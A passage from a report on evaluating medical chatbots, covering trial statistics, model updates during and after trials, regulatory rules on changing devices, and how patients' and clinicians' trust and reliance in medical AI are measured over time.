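Running more simulations does not solve this, because repeated runs of one script tend to have similar outcomes, as patients of the same clinician do. In the Oxford experiment, Bean and colleagues found that simulated users mostly chose the right service either every time or never in a given scenario. Suppose a developer runs ten emergency scripts 300 times each without a failure. With an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is about 150, so the 3,000 conversations carry only as much information as about 20 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 14%, rather than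 the one in 1,000 that the rule of three would give if all 3,000 were independent. This limit applies only to emergencies like those in the scripts.

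## When the model is updated during or after the trial

Large trials take a long time, and few developers leave a chatbot unchanged while one runs. Almost everything behind a chatbot can change while its name stays the same, so a trial's result may not apply to later versions. A drug trial's result still applies to tablets made five years later because the manufacturer has to put the same active ingredient at the same dose into every batch.

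Besides the model, developers also change its instructions, the way it retrieves documents and the safeguards on its replies, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A company that builds its chatbot on another firm's model doesn't control all the changes, because that firm can update the model.

### Studies and models on one calendar

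Halfway through the AMIE study, after 50 conversations, Brodeur and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model from the same family, because the research computers could no longer keep up. They expected performance to drop only minimally. The planned safety review came after ten patients, so it covered only conversations with Pro.

The study's main results combine the two models. Reporting each model's results separately would not show whether Flash was as good as the other model. With about 50 patients per model and 90% accuracy for both, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would extend about 12 percentage points in each direction.

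The Rosie trial took much longer. According to Gallagher, the researchers enrolled participants from October 2023 to December 2024 and finished the 12-month follow-up in December 2025. The first participants finished their year before the last ones joined, so an update during the trial could have reached some people early in pregnancy and others after they had finished.

| Study | Participants took part | Results published | Time from first participant to publication |
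|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford experiment | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | 18 months |
| AMIE | April to November 2025 | October 2026 | 18 months |
| Rosie | October 2023 to December 2025 | Late 2026 | About 3 years |

Developers can replace a model faster than researchers can test it and publish the results. By July 2026, ChatGPT used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 instead of GPT-4o, which the Oxford experiment had tested. Google had moved from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4 by the time *The Lancet* published the AMIE study.

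Some of the delay is avoidable. A 12-month follow-up has to take 12 months, but Rosie's results took roughly another year to appear after the follow-up ended. The AMIE preprint made results available seven months before the *Lancet* version.

### Is every trial out of date?

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get medical software authorised, argues that a study done before release measures only "a snapshot" of one model version and one test population. Its *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) proposes moving most of the effort to monitoring after release. The firm sells related services, but its point about timing is sound. If a trial takes 18 months and each model version is replaced after six, the published result will describe a version that has already been replaced.

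Model updates also make it easy to use trial results selectively. A developer can advertise a good result from an old version and dismiss a bad one by saying the model has since improved. To be consistent, the developer would have to explain in both cases which changes matter to the result.

One answer to the objection is that many of the failures in trials do not come from the model. Some clinicians never read AMIE's transcripts, and Kenyan clinical officers often followed only part of AI Consult's advice. A more knowledgeable model would not have fixed either problem. The findings most likely to go out of date are those about errors in the replies themselves, such as when a chatbot gave a user in Britain the Australian emergency number.

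The Oxford participants' trouble choosing among the models' suggestions falls somewhere in between. A newer model might avoid it by asking better questions and giving one clear instruction. It seems reasonable to assume such a problem persists until someone tests the new version with users, since no one could tell from exam scores whether it was gone.

Researchers can also test a service instead of a fixed model. A trial of a nurse helpline remains useful after some of the nurses leave, because the helpline hires people with the same qualifications and trains them in the same way. Before a chatbot trial, researchers could similarly set rules for which updates the developer may make, which tests each update must pass and who can block it. The trial's result would then apply to the service for as long as the developer followed those rules.

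The comparison with a helpline is limited because an update can replace the whole chatbot overnight, whereas a helpline replaces a few nurses at a time and experienced colleagues can catch a newcomer's mistakes. The trial's result is also an average over all the versions patients used, so a bad version that ran for a month could go unnoticed.

### Bridging to a new version

Bridging means using a small amount of new evidence to apply an old trial's result to a new version of the model. Makers of generic drugs do something similar. They usually show in a small group of volunteers that their copy produces nearly the same level of the drug in the blood, rather than repeating the original trials. This works because the same level of the same molecule should have the same effect. No known measurement plays this role for chatbots, so researchers need several kinds of evidence.

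In the sudden headache example, the developer would first run the old and new versions on the same benchmark with the same grader, including many variations of the brain bleed case. It could then run the new version silently on recorded conversations, although this would not test how it questions patients. Finally, researchers would randomly assign people to one version or the other and measure the step that produced the benefit in the original trial. If the old version helped by getting more people to hospital, they should measure where people go rather than how much they like the chat.

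This last study can be much smaller than the original trial. But if 90% of people choose the right service with the old version, researchers would still need about 560 people per group to rule out a drop of more than 5 percentage points, assuming the versions are equally good and the study has 80% power.

Bridging fails if the benchmark does not measure what matters in use. In the Oxford experiment, a model's exam score on a topic poorly predicted how well its users did. An average score can also rise while important cases get worse, as happened in a round of training that Cura 1T's developers discarded. If the benchmark questions have leaked into the new model's training data, its score may rise even if the model is no better.

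Losses can also build up over several updates. If the rules allow each new version to be up to 2 points worse than the previous one, then after five updates the chatbot could be 10 points worse than the version in the trial, even though it passed every comparison. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the one in the trial, which is possible only if they can still run it. A company that rents a model from another firm may lose access when that firm retires it.

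Some updates change a chatbot too much for a small study to extend the original trial's results to the new version. For example, a trial of a chatbot that receives only what patients type does not cover a version that also reads their medical records, because that version can make new kinds of mistakes, such as relying on an outdated diagnosis. A small study also cannot rule out rare harm from the new version, as the rule of three shows.

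### Trials that allow for new versions

In a platform trial, researchers test several treatments under one protocol and can add or drop treatments as they go. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19, stopped testing hydroxychloroquine in June 2020 after finding no benefit, and later added other drugs. A chatbot trial could add and drop model versions in the same way. Two versions tested at once can share a control group, so the trial would need three groups instead of the four needed for two separate trials.

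Researchers should compare each version only with control patients who joined while that version was in the trial. Otherwise, a version tested in December could look worse than one tested in June because more people have flu in winter, or because people in the control group may be getting better advice from their own chatbots by then.

Platform trials save setup time, but each version of the model still needs enough patients. Detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5% takes about 21,600 patients in total. Enrolling that many at the pace of the Kenyan trial would take 27 weeks, or longer after allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. If developers replace the model every three months, a platform trial therefore cannot detect a difference of this size in treatment failure, but it can assess more common outcomes, such as whether people choose the right service.

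Another option is a staggered roll-out, also called a stepped-wedge trial. Suppose 12 clinics want a chatbot. Each month, three clinics chosen at random start using it, and researchers compare them with the clinics still waiting. All 12 have it after four months, so the design appeals to health services that have already decided to introduce the chatbot.

An update halfway through this trial would complicate it, because the last clinics would start with a different version from the first. Researchers could also randomise the order in which clinics receive the update. If every clinic switched on the same day, as the single practice in the AMIE study did, researchers could not separate the effect of the new model from the effects of the season or of growing experience with the system.

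Developers with many users can randomise individuals instead. They could give a new version to a random 5% of users, compare them with people still on the old version, and extend the update only if their results are no worse. This limits how many people a bad update can harm. But it only compares one version with another, so it cannot show whether either is better than no chatbot.

### Setting an alarm

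Monitoring can detect problems that appear after a trial or roll-out ends. The team decides in advance what to count, how many bad results should trigger an alarm, and how to respond.

Suppose doctors review a random sample of 200 conversations every week. The version tested in the trial made a serious error in 2% of conversations, so the doctors expect to find about four a week. The team sets an alarm to sound if they find ten or more in a week. The table shows how often the alarm would sound if an update changed the error rate.

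| True share of conversations with a serious error | Errors expected in the sample | Chance of an alarm in one week | Chance of an alarm within four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 4 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 4% | 8 | 28% | 73% |
| 6% | 12 | 77% | Over 99% |

If nothing has changed, a false alarm will sound about once every two and a half years. If the error rate doubles, the alarm will probably sound within a month but could take longer. Until it does, patients in a service with 5,000 conversations a week would experience about 100 extra serious errors every week. A lower alarm limit or a larger sample would catch the problem sooner, but the lower limit would cause more false alarms and the larger sample would give the doctors more work. At five minutes per conversation, they already spend about 17 hours a week on the reviews.

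Random samples can miss rare emergencies. Samples of 200 conversations might go months without including anyone with a brain bleed, so the team should also review every conversation about a sudden or severe headache. As in the AMIE study, reviewers could miss a symptom the patient never mentioned, so the team would also need to follow up with some patients.

An LLM could review far more conversations than doctors can. But if the LLM's developer updated it, the error count might change even though the chatbot had not. The team could check for this by having the LLM mark a fixed set of old conversations again each week.

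### What the FDA requires when a device changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software that meets the legal definition of a device. Its rules are based on the assumption that the agency can judge a device at one point in time and that the device will then stay largely the same, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Important changes generally require a new submission.

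A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) allows a manufacturer to make foreseeable changes to a device without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The manufacturer describes the planned changes and how it will test them, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Congress authorised these plans in 2022. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes what they should contain.

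For example, a plan for a headache chatbot might let the maker switch to a newer model if, on a fixed set of cases, it recognises at least as many brain bleeds as the original. The maker could not use that plan to make the chatbot start recommending medicines. PCCPs resemble the rules for updates that a trial of a service would need, but they help less when a model supplier makes a change without warning.

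In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on this problem in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which includes LLMs. Device makers might detect such changes through contracts with their suppliers or technical checks, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). They could also cite confidential information that model suppliers give the FDA about their models, including commitments to announce updates. Taking part would be voluntary, and suppliers may have little reason to do so.

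Under the approach in the paper, makers would first run benchmarks on the finished product, not just on the underlying model. They would then confirm the results with methods ranging from running the product silently on real cases to a prospective study. The FDA is considering not requiring a prospective study for every device, which is more lenient than Thirunavukarasu's view that no benchmark can replace a randomised trial.

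The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if makers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Innolitics supports this trade, but Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before and been reluctant to make them. Closer monitoring can replace earlier evidence only for harms that it would detect quickly. If patients use a chatbot at home and nobody learns what happened to them, the maker could monitor every conversation and still not find out that a patient with a brain bleed had stayed in bed.

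The FDA states in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, so none of this is policy yet. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that the paper received more than 500 comments, which gave conflicting advice. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years.

Sources differ on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that it apparently had not, but Innolitics reports that the agency cleared a product called UpDoc in December 2025. In UpDoc, an LLM handles the conversation and a fixed protocol determines the medical action. The sources may disagree about whether such a product counts. Its clearance would be weak precedent for a system like AMIE, which uses an LLM to suggest diagnoses.

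### Decision support for clinicians

US law excludes software for clinicians from the definition of a medical device if it meets four conditions, which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices, and it must work with medical information. It must also make recommendations to a health professional and let that person independently review the reasons for them instead of relying mainly on the software.

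A chatbot may meet these conditions if it shows a doctor the relevant guidelines and the doctor has time to check them. The FDA considers such a review less likely when decisions are time-critical, so a tool that advises emergency staff on a possible brain bleed would probably not qualify. The January 2026 guidance does not explain how the conditions apply to LLMs. Software that qualifies doesn't need a PCCP, so a hospital that buys it should ask how the maker tests updates.

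### The EU and the UK

The EU's AI Act treats updates similarly to the FDA. Makers of high-risk systems need a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes they planned and documented at the first assessment. These requirements do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, agreed on joint principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada in 2023. In October 2026, US and UK officials discussed their work on rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

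### Consumer chatbots outside the device rules

US device rules do not cover software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease, such as a chatbot that suggests exercise or sleep routines. They also do not cover a chatbot that only books appointments for a clinic. The exclusion for clinical decision support applies only to software for health professionals, so a chatbot sold to patients for diagnosing their symptoms could be a device, although the FDA can choose not to enforce its rules for some low-risk products.

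General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify because classification depends largely on intended use. OpenAI described its health feature as "designed for health and wellness", yet many people use chatbots to find out what is causing their symptoms. The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which of these products are devices. In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that consumer tools were spreading while no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. For now, people with a sudden headache may be getting advice from a chatbot whose maker does not have to show the FDA that its latest update is safe.

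Courts may have to deal with updates before the FDA does. A former pastor from Florida sued OpenAI over advice from GPT-4o the day before the company launched the health feature. CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says he claims that the model played down his dizziness and swings in blood pressure, and that he delayed treatment for about six weeks before nearly dying of a blood clot in the lungs in July 2025. OpenAI denies the allegations.

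The plaintiff wants the court to suspend the health feature until an independent audit shows that it is safe. His old conversations with GPT-4o may help to show whether that model harmed him, but the feature launched with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and the conversations are weak evidence of what those models would have told him. An auditor could start by sending the newer models the same messages.

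## How trust in a medical AI forms and how it is measured

Most patients have to decide whether to depend on a chatbot without being able to check whether its latest update is safe. Suppose the person with the sudden headache tells a researcher that she distrusts chatbots, but that night she describes her headache to one and follows its advice to go to hospital.

A patient who is reluctant to depend on a chatbot but follows its advice to go to hospital for a headache shows low trust and high reliance. Trust is her willingness to depend on the chatbot when something is at stake, and reliance is what she does with its advice. Neither affects the chatbot's trustworthiness, which depends on how often it gives the right advice about headaches like hers.

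It is reasonable for her to go even if she thinks the chatbot is usually wrong, because an unnecessary trip would take a few hours, while ignoring a brain bleed could kill her. She would have needed much more trust to follow advice to lie down in a dark room, because she could have died if that advice was wrong. Whether people follow reassuring advice is therefore better evidence of trust than whether they follow cautious advice.

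People can also cooperate without trust when they have no alternative or when someone else limits the risk, according to *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a widely used account of trust between people at work. For example, some chatbot users have no doctor to ask, and the patients in the AMIE study had a physician watching.

People can also trust a machine without using it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automated machines, gives the example of operators who trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a patient may believe a chatbot's advice to go to hospital but still stay at home because nobody else can look after the children.

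### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important. They argue trust depends on how a person judges the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means skill in a particular area, benevolence means wanting to do good to the person for reasons other than profit, and integrity means keeping to principles the person accepts.

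A patient might trust a chatbot's ability to recognise a brain bleed but doubt the company's benevolence, because the company earns more when people use its product more. She might also question the company's integrity if she suspects it will share her medical history. Such separate judgements could explain why most AMIE patients would have used the system again although fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential. A single question about trust would combine these judgements, so a developer who saw a low score would not know whether to improve the diagnoses or the privacy policy.

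People also differ in their general readiness to trust, which Mayer and colleagues call propensity. They expect propensity to matter most before someone knows anything about the other party. They expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people can judge by reputation, and benevolence to matter more once the two parties have dealt with each other. Mayer and colleagues proposed these ideas for later researchers to test.

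The account does not fully apply to software, because Mayer and colleagues were writing about parties that seem to act by choice. A chatbot has no goodwill towards a patient, even if its replies sound kind. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, argues that trust in medical AI should rest on how people design and oversee the system and on who answers for its mistakes. That seems a sounder basis than a friendly tone, but patients at home see much more of the tone than of the oversight.

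### Does trust in machines grow in stages?

Muir, who studied factory automation, adapted ideas about trust between people to machines. In this account, trust begins with predictability, when a person can anticipate what the machine will do. It then rests on dependability, as the machine proves consistent, and finally on faith, a general belief that the machine will handle situations the person has not yet seen.

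Muir and Moray tested the idea in 1996 with people running a simulated milk pasteurising plant. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, their results suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first. A later team repeated the task in two experiments, one with engineering students like those in the original study. They report in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* that dependability was the best predictor of trust at the start and that predictability and faith became important later, which matches neither Muir's prediction nor the 1996 result.

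The evidence therefore does not support a fixed sequence of stages. Researchers should not assume that a new user's trust is shallow, since someone may have faith in a chatbot from the first day because of its reputation.

### Trust that matches the system

Lee and See changed the goal from increasing trust to making it appropriate. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust can lead people to use a system where they shouldn't, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a faulty navigation system off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust can lead people to reject a system that would have helped, as some paper mill workers did with automated controls.

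A person's trust in a medical AI can be accurate on average but wrong for each task. In the Oxford experiment, the models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time but chose the right health service only about 56% of the time. Someone who expected them to be right 75% of the time on both tasks would have been almost exactly right on average, but would have trusted them too little to name conditions and too much to choose a health service. For someone with a brain bleed, trusting them too much to choose a health service is the more dangerous mistake.

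Lee and See use "functional specificity" to mean the ability to distinguish between a system's functions, and "temporal specificity" to mean how closely trust follows changes in the system over time. Temporal specificity matters when a developer updates a chatbot. A related property, resolution, is how much trust changes when the system's capability does. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 60% and a user's trust barely moved, that trust would have poor resolution.

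To measure calibration, researchers need to know how accurate the system is on the task as well as how much people trust it. If a survey finds that 69% of users trust health chatbots, researchers cannot tell from that figure alone whether too many do.

### Attitude scales

Attitude scales, such as the one the AMIE patients completed, measure people's opinions of AI or a type of product in general. They are cheap to run, and researchers can use them to compare groups or countries. But these general opinions may not predict what a person does with a particular piece of advice.

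Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant. People who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% among those who scored low, although complacent people might be expected to miss more. Lee and See suggest that people who trust readily may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, but say the idea needs more research.

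*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) shows that stated trust can change without people feeling better able to use a chatbot. The experiment randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard disclaimer or more detailed information about the risks of LLMs. Some versions focused on health, and some explained why the errors occur. All participants then viewed the same five prepared health conversations and answered questions about trust.

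The detailed information lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations, a moderate effect, and the health-specific versions lowered it further. On average, the information did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. Confidence rose among people who knew more about AI and fell among those who disliked analytical thinking.

Among people who saw only the standard disclaimer, those with a poorer understanding of LLMs trusted them more and were more confident about when to rely on them. This suggests that some high trust comes from not knowing the risks. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare trust with the accuracy of a chatbot's advice, so the lower trust scores could reflect better calibration or needless distrust. Participants also had no decision of their own to make, so the experiment cannot show whether the information would have changed what they did.

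### Ratings of one encounter

Researchers can instead ask people about a specific system right after they have seen or used it. Boumans, Cramer and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups*, which tested an animated nurse for a Dutch hospital. The avatar appears on a screen that staff can wheel to a patient's bed, and it answers spoken questions using GPT-4o and the hospital's brochures.

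The participants were 165 adults over 40 from the Netherlands, the UK and the US. They watched a 1.2-minute video of a patient asking the avatar about a hip replacement, and imagined being that patient. They then watched a 1.3-minute video about delirium, sudden confusion that can follow surgery, and imagined being the patient's relative. After each video, they rated whether the avatar always gave good advice, acted truthfully and could be relied on.

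Average trust was 3.92 after the first video and 4.31 after the second, on a scale from 0 to 6 with a midpoint of 3. Nobody can tell from one minute of video whether a system always gives good advice, so these scores are better understood as a favourable first impression, though the researchers count them as a positive result. The participants were also not facing surgery, so they had nothing to lose if the avatar was wrong. Trust, as Mayer and colleagues define it, requires that kind of vulnerability.

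The difference between the two scores is also hard to interpret. Boumans and colleagues expected people to trust the avatar more in the patient's role than in the relative's, but found the reverse. Everyone saw the videos in the same order, and the topics differed, so the difference may reflect the role, the topic or having already watched the avatar once.

Participants also rated how much parts of the display contributed to their trust. On-screen text scored highest, at 4.42, and the nurse's uniform lowest, at 3.43. No one saw a version without the uniform, so these ratings are people's guesses about why they trusted the avatar rather than measured effects. Acceptance of the avatar averaged only 2.65, below the midpoint, which suggests that some people found it trustworthy but did not want to use it.

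Boumans and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not interact with the avatar, and recommend longer, live tests. In a live conversation, people could ask their own questions and perhaps notice mistakes. But a rating given right afterwards still could not reflect what happened when they followed the advice.

### Following, checking and overriding

Measuring trust by what people do avoids the problem of people saying one thing and doing another. Researchers can record whether a person follows the AI's advice, checks it elsewhere or overrides it, but they also need to know whether the advice was right. Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients with the same AI, which gives each doctor the right advice for 80 patients.

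| | Right advice followed (out of 80) | Wrong advice followed (out of 20) | All advice followed (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Second doctor | 64 | 16 | 80 |

Two doctors could each follow 80% of the advice from an AI that is right 80% of the time. The first follows all of the right advice and none of the wrong, while the second follows 80% of each. A hospital that recorded only how often each doctor followed the advice would rate them as equally well calibrated.

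Researchers should also record what people would have done without the advice, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same conclusion alone. Kopka and colleagues did this by having participants choose before and after reading the advice. But committing to an answer first may make people less willing to change it.

Checking is the hardest of these behaviours to interpret. A doctor who opens the source behind an answer may distrust the AI or may check everything out of habit, and the log cannot show whether the doctor read the page. For patients at home, the log usually ends with the chatbot's reply, so it misses any checking they do afterwards.

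An AI can help a doctor even when the doctor overrides it. For example, a doctor might reject its suggested diagnosis but order an important test because of it. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that measures of trust, reliance and acceptance often fail to show when decision support is useful to clinicians. They accept that these measures can be meaningful but want researchers to look beyond them.

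Too little reliance is also a problem. People often override an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are. According to an essay that Medical Economics reported on in August 2026, about 75% of studies on this tendency have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. A study that looks only for doctors who follow bad advice would miss patients harmed because a doctor rejected good advice.

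### Physicians who received wrong advice

Researchers can test calibration directly by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it.

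The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for one group and left the control group's unaltered. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

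| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The averages include the three cases without deliberate errors. If both groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnostic accuracy on the other three would be about 29 points. The physicians given faulty advice would then have been right in about 62% of those three cases, so they must have resisted or ignored many of the errors.

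About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. By this basic measure, the groups relied on it to a similar extent even though half of the recommendations given to one group were wrong, so their reliance was not calibrated to its accuracy. The physicians had little chance to adjust, however, because they saw only six cases and the model's errors can sound plausible.

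The trial does not show how much of the gap was due to automation bias. In *Trust or Verify?*, their registration of the trial, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) planned to treat a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger bias. But the control group had useful advice on all six cases, and the other group on only three. A physician in the second group who recognised and ignored every error would still have had useful advice on fewer cases, and might have scored lower as a result. The researchers could have separated the two effects by including a group with no AI.

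*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a simulated study that compared the performance of 223 health professionals with a baseline. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision much more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy to below the baseline. The review also reports that showing people the reasons for an AI's advice does not reliably prevent this drop in accuracy, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more.

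An experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) produced much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
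|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. Every radiologist first saw ten correct suggestions, which may have made them less careful, but the experiment had no comparison group that started without them.

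Experts may also gain less from good advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), an LLM's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the improvement. The doctors who benefit most from an AI may therefore be the least able to tell when it is wrong, and patients usually have even less knowledge to check it with.

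### A simple rule for how trust changes

An invented rule can illustrate how good and bad experiences might change trust. Let *t* be a person's trust, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete):

- After a good experience, trust moves a tenth of the way to 1: new *t* = *t* + 0.1 × (1 − *t*).
- After a bad experience, it moves three tenths of the way to 0: new *t* = *t* − 0.3 × *t*.

Someone whose trust starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after ten good visits to the chatbot. One failure cuts this to 0.58, and it takes nine more good visits to get back to 0.83. The steps of 0.1 and 0.3 reflect the common belief that trust is slow to build and quick to lose, and are not estimated from data.

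Some evidence supports that belief. In Muir and Moray's experiments, any sign of incompetence significantly reduced operators' trust, even when it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Other researchers have found that failures damage trust in machines more than trust in people, and that trust can take longer to recover, depending on how serious the failure was.

Trust that is already high has more room to fall than to rise, so a large drop after a failure does not prove that failures carry more weight than successes. If trust is at 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each visit moves it a tenth of the way toward 1 after a success or toward 0 after a failure, a good visit would add less than 0.02 and a failure would take away about 0.08. To test whether failures carry more weight, researchers would need to compare good and bad experiences among people whose trust starts near the middle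 of the scale.

Other findings contradict the rule. In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, trust fell when faults occurred but recovered soon afterwards, and many later studies have found the same pattern. With a few exceptions, Muir and Moray's operators changed their trust very little with experience. Beger cites a study in which people trusted an AI more after it made a mistake if they were given a plausible explanation. Lee and See report that trust follows a system's performance closely in some people and hardly at all in others, so no single pair of steps would fit everyone.

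Much of this evidence comes from industrial tasks, where operators can soon see that a pump has failed. Patients often get no such feedback. This matters because, under the rule, a person's trust after many visits settles around an average that depends on the share that seem to go well.

| Visits that seem to go well | Average trust with equal steps | Average trust with the larger step after failure |
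|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.86 |

If trust rises after a good visit by as much as it falls after a bad one, average trust matches the share of good visits. With the larger step after failure, people who notice every failure trust the chatbot less than it deserves. But if it gives good advice on 75% of visits and the user notices only one in five of its failures, 95% of visits seem to go well. Trust then settles around 0.86, which is too high even though the user reacts strongly to failure.

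## Whether trust has to be observed over time

A questionnaire filled in after a patient's first chat describes the trust of a beginner. By the time someone asks a chatbot about a sudden headache, they may have used it fifty times. The case for following trust over months or years has four steps:

1. The safety of a medical AI depends partly on how people rely on it in actual use.
2. People's reliance changes as they gain experience.
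3. A measurement at first use does not predict that change.
4. Researchers therefore have to follow trust over repeated use.

The argument's premise is about reliance and its conclusion is about trust, so it also depends on the assumption that trust drives reliance. If trust does not drive reliance, researchers could skip the questionnaires and record what people do.

### A telehealth study that did not measure trust

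Brodeur and colleagues write that trust is "built over time with repeated interactions", and say that experience with telehealth (remote care, for example by video) suggests this.

The study cited for the claim that trust has to be observed over time does not support it, because it did not ask about trust or survey patients. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of Clinician-Patient Video Visits*, Palakshappa, Hale and colleagues (2024) surveyed clinicians at a US health system in May 2020 and again in March 2021 about how many visits took place by video, how often the connection worked and what went wrong. They expected clinicians to report fewer problems as they gained experience, but the rate of successful connections did not change significantly. The share of clinicians who complained of poor connectivity rose from 30.5% to 37.1%.

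Brodeur and colleagues see the lasting improvement in their patients' attitudes to AI as early evidence that trust grows with repeated use. But each patient used AMIE only once, so the improvement cannot show this. The claim may still be true, but it needs other evidence.

### The same chatbot can become less safe

An invented example shows why reliance matters for safety. Suppose 1,000 people with a brain bleed consult a chatbot that wrongly tells 50 of them to rest at home. If those 50 are new users, 25 of them check with a nurse and go to hospital, and the other 25 stay at home. If they have had a year of good answers about colds and rashes, only five check and 45 stay at home. The chatbot is equally accurate in both cases, but almost twice as many people are in danger in the second. A benchmark could not detect this change, and a trial that ended after a month would probably miss it too.

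How much it matters to observe trust over time depends on who uses the system repeatedly. A patient may use PreA only once, before a hospital appointment, so there is little change in that patient's reliance to track. The specialist may read a dozen PreA reports in a few days, so researchers studying a tool like this should track how specialists' reliance changes.

### Does reliance change with use?

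The largest relevant study to measure people's views of a chatbot repeatedly was about relationship advice. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 992 adults who talked to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that knew nothing about them, one that remembered their earlier sessions, or one that had a summary of their answers to a long survey.

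In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and more useful over the five days, and they became more willing to act on its advice. The changes were small, at about 0.15 standard deviations per session for competence and 0.08 for willingness to act. People's ratings of how appropriate the replies were did not change, which suggests that familiarity alone can raise confidence. However, nobody checked whether the advice was good, and the study was too short to show whether the rise would continue.

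Studies more closely related to health are much smaller. Goel, Mott and Ford (2026), in *The Labor of Storytelling*, interviewed 21 people with chronic illnesses, many of whom used AI to track symptoms or prepare for appointments. Participants said their trust grew through repeated use. But the researchers interviewed each person only once, so these accounts rely on memory, and people who now trust a chatbot may remember their trust growing more steadily than it did.

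The interviews also showed that greater trust did not always lead to greater reliance. Some participants relied on AI as a friend or "a very good listening doctor", while others used it purely as a tool. Many turned to AI during a flare-up or before an important appointment, when people have little energy to check answers, so they may rely heavily on a chatbot without trusting it more than usual.

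In *GROW*, Shah, Lalwani and Salam (2026) tested an AI coach that helps students set goals and reflect on their well-being. Thirty students completed the one-week study. Some said they felt understood when the coach remembered their midterms or followed up on an earlier conversation, and the researchers link this to greater trust. The study did not use a trust scale, so it cannot show how much trust changed or when.

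The best medical evidence on this question comes from clinicians' behaviour. In the first Penda study, clinicians left far fewer of AI Consult's red alerts unresolved after the first month than during it. Coaching may explain much of this change, but the cause matters little for monitoring, because a hospital that measured reliance only in the first month would have misjudged it in later months.

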